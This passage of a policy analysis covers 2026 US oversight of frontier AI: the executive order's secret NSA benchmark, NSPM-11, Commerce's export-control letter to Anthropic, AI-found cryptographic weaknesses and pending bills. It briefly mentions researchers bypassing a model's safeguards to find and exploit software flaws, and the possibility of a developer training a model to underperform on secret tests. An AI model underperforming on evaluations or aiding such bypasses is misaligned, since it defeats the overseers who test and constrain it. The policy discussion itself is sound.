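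The wording of the passage on the NSA Director did not change, and the draft already contained the clause disclaiming licensing. Sacks dropped his opposition once the window was shorter, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). He seems to have objected to delay and to regulation in general, whichever agency was in charge.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

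Much of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is about defending the government's own computers. Section 3, which deals with frontier models, gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to set up two things, in consultation with several White House officials and with Commerce through NIST. Two of the three lead agencies, Treasury and CISA, are civilian.

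One of their tasks was to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The tests would show which models were capable enough to count as covered frontier models. The order leaves that decision to the NSA Director, who must consult other Department of War officials, the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA. NIST has a say in designing the process, but the order does not list it among those the Director must consult.

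The wording is ambiguous. The preceding sentence is about determining the threshold, so the director might have the power only to set the level a model has to reach. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, reads it as also giving him the final decision on each model, and therefore sees an intelligence agency as the judge of a private product. The two readings differ little in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold will largely decide which models cross it.

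The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company could ask whether a model it was still developing qualified. If it did, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. The public might wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the limited release. The order specifies neither a penalty for companies that don't participate nor what should happen if the testers find something alarming.

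Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and Section 5 preserves departments' existing legal powers. Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

The director's role is much narrower than the one NSDD-145 gave his predecessor in 1984, which included a veto over civilian security standards. Under the 2026 order he decides which models are dangerous enough to deserve early attention. Designation does not require a developer to encrypt the model's weights, vet its staff or let anyone inspect its servers.

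The order mentions preventing theft only as a general aim, in a policy statement about protecting "American ingenuity and intellectual property". Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That would cover a thief who used AI to hack a developer, but American prosecutors can rarely arrest a foreign intelligence officer.

The order requires protection for models while the government has access to them, including safeguards against insiders. It does not specify whether "access" means sending questions to the developer's servers or receiving a copy of the weights. A copy would give thieves a second place to steal the weights from. Even without one, the testers would collect valuable information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details in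 federal systems could make those systems a target. It also notes that agencies must do the new work the order assigns them within their existing budgets.

### NSPM-11 and help against theft

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that the memorandum was partly meant to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Most of it concerns how the military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, and only one paragraph, section 4(c), covers theft.

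That paragraph directs the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director to develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days (by 3 October). The NSA Director is to work through the agency's AI Security Center. The partnerships are meant to help secure the country's most advanced AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks", so the memorandum treats theft and distillation together. An intelligence or defence agency is well placed to provide most of the help on offer, such as threat intelligence, staff vetting, mock attacks and better data-centre security.

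Commerce has no part in this work, and Trump did not address the memorandum to it. Homeland Security and the FBI received it but have no role in section 4(c), although both do related work. The agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", so a developer could hear from several of them separately.

The memorandum also offers developers technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", the companies that supply the military. But those companies accept security requirements as part of their contracts, and NIST writes the main requirements for protecting sensitive unclassified information. Section 4(c) attaches no requirements to the help it offers developers, so a company could accept warnings about foreign hackers and decline advice on its data centre.

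Section 5(e) of the memorandum does call for baseline security practices. The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA Director were to write them for the "national security enterprise", meaning the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. The list of departments they were to coordinate with includes Treasury and Energy but again omits Commerce. The baseline covers the government's use of AI but does not cover a developer's own training servers.

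In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If a company installs a copy of its weights on one of these networks, that copy falls under the NSA Director's authority over national security systems. The original, on the company's own servers, has no comparable federal protection, so a thief would have reason to target it first.

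Partnerships also depend on trust, and the Pentagon, the department leading them, had recently fought with Anthropic, one of the most important developers. In February it had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, as the Brennan Center recounts. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no supplier should be able to disable a system the military depends on. Agencies may make exceptions for purposes such as sharing threat intelligence. The Pentagon could therefore still have warned Anthropic about spies while refusing to buy from it, but Anthropic had reason to be careful about what it revealed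 in return.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, says that CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

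According to the *Journal*, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on what a model can do might help such people choose which model to use. But the *Journal*'s sources described a halt to public reports in general, which would also cover findings of no use to attackers. A White House spokeswoman said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

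Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued mainly that outside researchers and companies learn from open results. He also pointed out that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese and American models and had reported serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. Businesses choosing a model could use those findings to avoid unsafe products, an argument likely to appeal to an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI.

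Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and he wanted CAISI to publish "to the extent possible". He did not ask the White House to reduce the NSA's role. He called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and mentioned the risk that adversaries would steal American technology. In his letter, he credited the NSA with knowledge of attacks and CAISI with research that other people can use. A standard for protecting weights would need both, though Budd was writing about evaluations.

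### OpenAI's alternative

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposed that Congress establish CAISI permanently by statute, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test the models and their safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block a release. If it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

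The NSA would still contribute under this plan. OpenAI wanted national security agencies to lend staff and data to CAISI, and wanted CAISI to have access to classified computers for its tests. The arrangement resembles the one Congress chose for NBS in 1987, but OpenAI also proposed giving CAISI the money and specialists that NBS had lacked.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless praised the executive order for getting "the balance right". SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that another executive, Chris Lehane, said the company would press Trump to move the evaluations to CAISI. Lehane praised CAISI's "sophisticated testing" and its close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also wanted clear criteria for when a model reaches the threshold, which a secret benchmark would make hard to provide.

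OpenAI had commercial reasons to like this plan. The company would keep the final decision on each of its releases, and a federal law would replace state rules on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the plan, treats the evaluator's inability to block a release as the central issue. Mandatory testing would still put some pressure on developers, because the plan would require them to publish the findings and explain how they responded. But a company in a close race might accept the embarrassment and release its model anyway.

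The plan deals with theft separately from testing. Unlike NSPM-11, it would require developers to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. They would also have to report any unauthorised access to sensitive weights. OpenAI does not say which agency would define adequate protection, but it proposes that CAISI set standards for periodic technical assessments by outside firms, covering subjects that include "frontier model security". CAISI would then influence how those firms judged a company's defences, even if another body wrote the security requirements.

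### Reasons and objections

The administration defended its approach as a way to improve security without slowing American companies. At a conference in August, Cairncross said that an overly prescriptive set of rules could be obsolete within 48 hours (CIO Dive, 2026). He wanted a flexible structure through which government and industry could share information. Methods of attack do change quickly, but some defences last much longer, such as keeping track of where copies of the weights are.

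One argument for the NSA's role in the benchmark is that its staff break into foreign networks, so they can judge whether a model would help someone do the same. Hickok, a critic, accepts that secrecy has a purpose, since adversaries could use a published benchmark to work out which exploits the government can detect. A developer that knew the tests in advance might also train a model to do badly on them.

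She objects that secrecy will extend much further than this. Smaller companies and outside researchers will not know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently, and even a developer's own engineers may lack the clearance to find out. The order does not provide for an unclassified report to Congress or give GAO a role. Some scrutiny remains, because Congress's intelligence committees still oversee the NSA and GAO keeps its general powers. But the closed Senate inquiry into DES showed that a public summary can leave out a great deal.

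Some supporters of the order worry about the government's part in choosing trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein say that a secret benchmark combined with control over early access lets officials favor some companies over others. For example, a bank with early access can fix its software before criminals get the model, which gives it an advantage over rivals without access. They thought this risk was worth accepting because the alternative was government access through private arrangements with no stable rules. Hickok adds that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

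The privacy group EPIC objected to NSPM-11 for a different reason. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, a Biden-era memorandum whose accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI and required extra checks on others. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that NSPM-11 gives agencies no comparable instructions for protecting rights. The new memorandum's promise to respect the privacy of "American citizens" also omits non-citizens in the United States, who have constitutional rights too. The administration had already defended the change in the fact sheet it issued with NSPM-11, which said that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them too dependent on single suppliers.

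EPIC's complaint concerns how the government uses AI, and it would hold even if no official visited a developer. It becomes relevant to preventing the theft of model weights if the NSA or another agency examines servers where a developer also keeps its customers' conversations. Section 4(c) does not specifically limit what officials may look at or keep during such a visit. The memorandum's general ban on unlawful surveillance would still apply, and a company with enough bargaining power could write stricter terms into its agreement.

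The Brennan Center was more concerned about whether the civilian agencies could do their share of the work. It pointed to staff cuts at CISA, and thought Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI. The NSA had lost leaders in what the Center called a political purge, but had largely avoided deep cuts. If the civilian partners are weak, the NSA may dominate the joint work regardless of the order's terms, much as it dominated its working group with NIST after 1989.

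### The export-control letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a government letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

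The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

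Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had regularly sent such letters about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never used one as broadly as the Anthropic letter, which applied to foreigners of every nationality, including those from allied countries.

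The letter's legal basis was uncertain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The rule names particular countries, such as China and Russia, so it gives little support for a worldwide ban. Commerce had also concluded, in three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, that using software over the internet without receiving the underlying technology or source code is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

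On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

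The executive order had made the NSA's review voluntary, and its benchmark was not due until August. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, had used an older statute to force Anthropic to withdraw its best models within hours. The NSA's critics had feared that an intelligence agency would make decisions in secret, but Commerce was no more open. It did not publish its letter or explain to Anthropic what the danger was. Anthropic said it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

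CAISI, part of the same department, tested both the old and new safeguards during the dispute. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing, so the public learned this from Anthropic, which was under investigation.

The letter addressed what customers could do with the models and left the servers holding the weights no better protected against theft. Excluding foreign employees might have kept out a few foreign agents, but nationality is a poor test of loyalty. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, for example, were Americans who spied for foreign governments.

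Commerce could use export controls more directly to protect weights. A January 2025 rule from the Biden administration had extended the controls to some model weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and said it would have "stifled American innovation". Such a rule limits where a company may send its weights but would not stop a thief. Commerce could, however, make good security a condition of a licence, and NIST could supply the standard. The department would still need the intelligence agencies to tell it which attacks the standard must protect against.

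Anthropic made several promises to the government as it got its models back. It would give officials earlier access to its most capable models, report serious failures of its safeguards quickly, and assign staff and computing power to joint research. It would also work towards a "shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard" for frontier developers. Lutnick said in his letter that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to a set of commitments, according to DW, citing Reuters. Other developers could see what might happen to a company that declined to cooperate. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer said it was limiting the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

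## How government review worked from July to December 2026

Under Executive Order 14409, the government had until 1 August to set up its voluntary framework for early access to frontier models. The terms were still not public in early November, when The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not release information on the framework. The security case for secrecy is weaker for the terms on which a company hands over its model than for a benchmark, because the terms would reveal much less to an adversary.

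### Voluntary review and licensing

In October the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement for releasing a model. But Commerce had already used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that later received a similar request had good reason to comply, whether or not the law required it.

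VandeHei (2026) reports in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models, say who told him or identify the legal power that officials used. "Rejected" could mean a formal refusal, or only a conversation after which the company decided to wait. A company can challenge a formal order in court much more easily than advice it has chosen to follow.

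A licensing law would normally set a public standard for models, give officials a deadline for deciding, and let companies appeal. The order limits early access to 30 days for companies that volunteer, but it sets no public standard and allows no appeal. If officials are holding models back informally, developers could be worse off than under the formal licensing that David Sacks warned the president about in May.

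This kind of review also does not make the weights safer. When officials delay a release, the new model stays on the developer's servers and may be more capable than anything on the market. A foreign intelligence service then has more reason to steal it, because it cannot buy access to the model or distil it.

### The September accord and the Clayton task force

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could help protect weights if the auditors examined a company's servers and someone outside the company saw the results. In December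 VandeHei still described the developers as securing and policing themselves.

Trump issued his order on the term "super intelligence" at the same time, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). An NSA announcement on the agency's website from around 30 September still used the old name of its AI Security Center, but the website had changed the name by December. The centre's authority does not seem to have grown with the new name, since the NSA describes its purpose in much the same terms as before. CAISI also changed its name but remained part of NIST.

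By December, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was chairing the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force, or "SI Force". VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, but the White House has not given that work as a reason. The appointment does resemble Cairncross's plan in May for an evaluation centre under Clayton's office.

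In a statement on 5 December, Clayton wrote that frontier developers must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). He was responding to a week of alarm about encryption, in which the NSA had a much larger part than NIST. The accord was a voluntary promise to the president with no evident penalty for breaking it, but it gave an intelligence official a public standard to cite when pressing companies to act responsibly.

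### Two sets of discoveries

On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. Its unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on two of those standards (Sabin 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of independent cryptographers, found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

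A second set of discoveries remains secret. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

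Earlier, on 2 December, the NSA had told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use, but did not name the companies or the algorithms. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

On the same day the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement, which said that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the three leading AI developers, supported the faster transition. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (quoted in Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

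The two messages were compatible, because replacing encryption takes years and has to start well before an attack becomes practical. But Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. By 5 December an American official felt it necessary to tell people that their bank accounts were not being drained and that they did not need to hoard food.

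NIST, which is responsible for the civilian encryption standards, did not sign the joint statement. In its own statement, posted the next evening, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their transition, starting with the most critical systems.

Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's assurance seems to refer only to the published work on lattices. NIST did not say in its statement whether RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most web traffic, was affected, and it did not link to the statement from its home page. Soghoian found the NSA the most useful source of technical information that week, though he says much of the cryptographic community mistrusts the agency. According to VandeHei,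 the companies had told both CAISI and the NSA about their progress, so some people at NIST probably knew more than NIST disclosed in its statement.

### The request to pause research

VandeHei reports that in private conversations beginning in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to unnamed sources, the administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether they all did. The official statements do not mention any such request.

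Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story citing two unnamed people, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused this work at the NSA's request. Anthropic had held back since October, and Google's work had almost stopped in November. *The New York Times* had also reported that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The request is therefore fairly well supported, although nobody has published it.

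VandeHei's statement that the companies had not cracked encryption and the companies' admission that they found weaknesses can both be true. A mathematical weakness can make an attack require thousands of times less computation, but still more than anyone can perform. Cryptographers may call a cipher "broken" at that point, while everyone else would use the word only for a cipher whose messages somebody can read.

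According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to make progress of its own. A thief could target either the findings or the model that produced them. Limits on outgoing data help protect files as large as the weights, but they would do little to protect the key idea behind an attack, which might fit on a few pages that an employee could photograph or remember.

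The government reportedly responded to a fear of theft by asking for a pause in research, while Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how well to guard their models. A pause leaves fewer findings to steal, but it does not protect the weights. A thief who copied them and had enough chips could continue the research where the Americans had stopped. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and "tightened security around our most capable models", but they do not describe the measures or say that any agency required or inspected them.

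### Clearances and a first look

The NSA was considering going further, according to the same Reuters sources. Its draft rules would require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and would limit customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA might also require companies to show it any significant finding first. It had shown the proposals to AI companies, but Reuters could not determine whether the government intended them as formal requirements.

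Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case because the state had a strong interest in it, and that the government should decide "who sees what when". In June, OpenAI had wanted a civilian agency to evaluate its models. The two positions are consistent if Altman regards code-breaking as an exception, but that exception could become large as models improve at mathematics.

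A clearance rule would force the companies to seek exemptions for their foreign staff or reserve important research for Americans. One of the Reuters sources said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Vetting does reduce the risk that a foreign intelligence service could recruit a researcher, but the government rarely requires clearances for theoretical research it does not fund.

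A compulsory first look would go further than the voluntary review of academic papers in the early 1980s, because authors could ignore the results of that review. It might also need the safeguards described in the Justice Department's 1978 opinion. The government does not have to provide those safeguards when companies privately agree to hold back their findings.

Critics mainly argue that a pause will not work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters, since foreign companies could do the same research. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry and independent experts think research controls would harm national security. One Reuters source said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.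 Those estimates compare models in general, so they do not show how close China is to the same discoveries. Even so, a long pause carries a risk.

A pause would give banks and governments time to replace their encryption if Chinese researchers could get the knowledge only by stealing it, but it would mainly keep American defenders ignorant if those researchers could find it themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that another developer with a comparable model could make them too. Both companies have moved up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, so they do not seem to be counting on secrecy to last.

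### The NSA's skill and its conflict of interest

The NSA was well qualified to judge the danger. It claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and much of its work is breaking codes. CAISI and the Energy Department also evaluate models, but neither has comparable experience of breaking codes. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis, which is too strong a claim about testing in general.

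The NSA also used its knowledge to help defenders. According to VandeHei, it issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance told operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. Foreign governments can read the same advice and upgrade their own systems, which would make the NSA's spying harder, so its decision to speak up suggests that it cared about more than interception.

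Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA had found the weaknesses before the warning and kept them secret in order to exploit them. If so, it could have prevented a rushed and expensive migration by disclosing them years ago. He offers no evidence for this, and only people with access to classified information could say whether it is true. But the suspicion has a precedent, since the NSA and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for well over a decade.

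The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws it discovers. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people outside the intelligence and national security agencies to take part in these decisions, because keeping a flaw secret harms the whole economy.

The proposed first look would worsen this conflict, because the NSA would learn of a new weakness before most of the people who have to fix it and could use it against foreign targets in the meantime. The rule may have a sound defensive purpose, since the NSA can judge how serious a finding is and warn the operators of the most exposed systems first. But after Dual_EC_DRBG, outsiders have good reason to doubt that the NSA would always put defence first, and the reported proposals set no deadline for it to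 pass a finding on.

Outsiders tried to work out the secret from the NSA's guidance. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms it flagged that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which the government or the developers had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

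Foreign intelligence services can follow the same clues, so the secrecy may have hidden the method of attack but not its likely target. People who run hospital computers had to decide which rumours to believe. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep quiet and would lose access if they spoke. The people best able to check the NSA's judgement therefore cannot tell the public whether they agree with it.

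Anthropic published its lattice research, and independent cryptographers could explain within days why it posed no practical danger. Publishing a workable attack on encryption that banks still use would be much riskier, so the government had a better reason to keep the private discoveries secret. It could still have named the affected algorithms without describing the attack. That would have given adversaries a firmer clue, but defenders would also have known which systems to replace first.

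It is also unclear who would enforce the NSA's proposals. The NSA director has authority over national security systems, which do not include a private company's research. Reuters could not establish which agency would enforce the rules, and noted that the Commerce Department has historically controlled the spread of American cryptography. Commerce could try to use export controls, as it did in June, but a lasting requirement for clearances or early disclosure would probably need an act of Congress.

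## Bills and company proposals of 2026

Congress had not passed any such act by early December. VandeHei and Allen (2026) found "no new laws, no real enforcement" in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, eleven weeks after Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for regulation in September. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the White House firmly opposes regulating AI, though seven of the 26 founding members of a House caucus on AI safety are Republicans.

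Members of Congress have nevertheless introduced several bills, which differ on which agency should be in charge. Two of the five in the table rely on the Commerce Department, one on Homeland Security, one on the NSA and one on the Pentagon. Only the FRONTIER Act and the Senate bill on defence contractors deal directly with stolen weights.

| Bill | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Enforcement | Weights or testing | What becomes public |
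|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | NIST, with CAISI's help; all voluntary | CAISI, if the company agrees | None | Mainly testing, with some voluntary security standards | Standards; test results if CAISI's director chooses |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Both | Security frameworks, audit reports and final emergency orders, with redactions |
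| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | CISA | Companies report incidents | Fines of up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order | Neither; it covers shutting models down | No publication duty reported |
| American AI Security Act (House) | No security standard reported | The NSA | No penalty reported | Testing | No publication duty reported |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Senate) | The Secretary of Defense | Companies certify their own reports | The Pentagon's buying power | Weights, and some model behaviour | No publication duty reported |

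### A legal basis for CAISI, but no powers

No statute establishes CAISI, so a future administration could close it. On 18 June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill to establish it in law for five years. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously a week later, and that vote is the latest action listed in the American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

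Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), CAISI would evaluate and improve defences against several threats, including tampering, attacks through suppliers and "model extraction", which usually means distillation. It would also help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards on data-centre security and on protections built into hardware. CAISI's director would have to consult the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, and also AI developers before publishing a standard, but none of them would have a veto. CAISI would publish its definition of the models it covers, whereas Executive Order 14409 leaves the threshold to the NSA Director and keeps it classified.

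The bill gives CAISI no power to regulate. It also bars every level of government from regulating a developer's related activities on the basis of what the developer tells CAISI. That should make developers more candid. But if a developer told CAISI that its weights were badly protected, CAISI could only offer advice, and no other agency could use the information to require better protection.

CAISI would get $20 million a year, twice the maximum Congress allowed it for 2026, and could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own bill's funding "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million, the figure FedScoop found in a broader draft he had released earlier that month, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. In 1987 Congress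 gave NBS authority over standards but no money to use it, and the House could repeat part of that mistake. CAISI would also lose its legal basis after five years unless Congress renewed it.

A separate bill in October would ask NIST for guidance against distillation, which would not protect stored weights.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's more ambitious bill, the FRONTIER Act, has real penalties. He introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed in August for a committee vote in September.

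Under the June draft, CAISI would have certified the private firms that audit developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security certify the auditors and write the rules. The bill mentions neither NIST nor the NSA. If the regulator is separate from NIST, companies may discuss their weaknesses more freely with NIST because it cannot fine them. But the Under Secretary would start without NIST's specialists or guaranteed access to what the NSA knows about attacks.

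The duty to protect weights applies to a "large frontier developer", defined as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, over three years, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

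The bill leaves the level of security to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks, after taking public comment. The Under Secretary could require measurable protections, such as the ones RAND lists for SL4, or could merely require each company to describe what it already does. How well the bill would protect against theft depends largely on that choice.

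An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its framework. The company could require the auditor to work on its premises and take no notes away, which is sensible because a thief could use a detailed audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the protections were good enough, so a company that followed a weak framework could pass the annual audit but fail the verifier's review. The verifier would report at least every six months to Commerce and the company at the same time.

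Verifiers would look for catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone build a weapon, acting destructively with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A rival's theft of a model would not qualify just because the model is commercially valuable. But the definition includes risks from how a developer stores a model, so a verifier could ask what terrorists might do with poorly secured weights.

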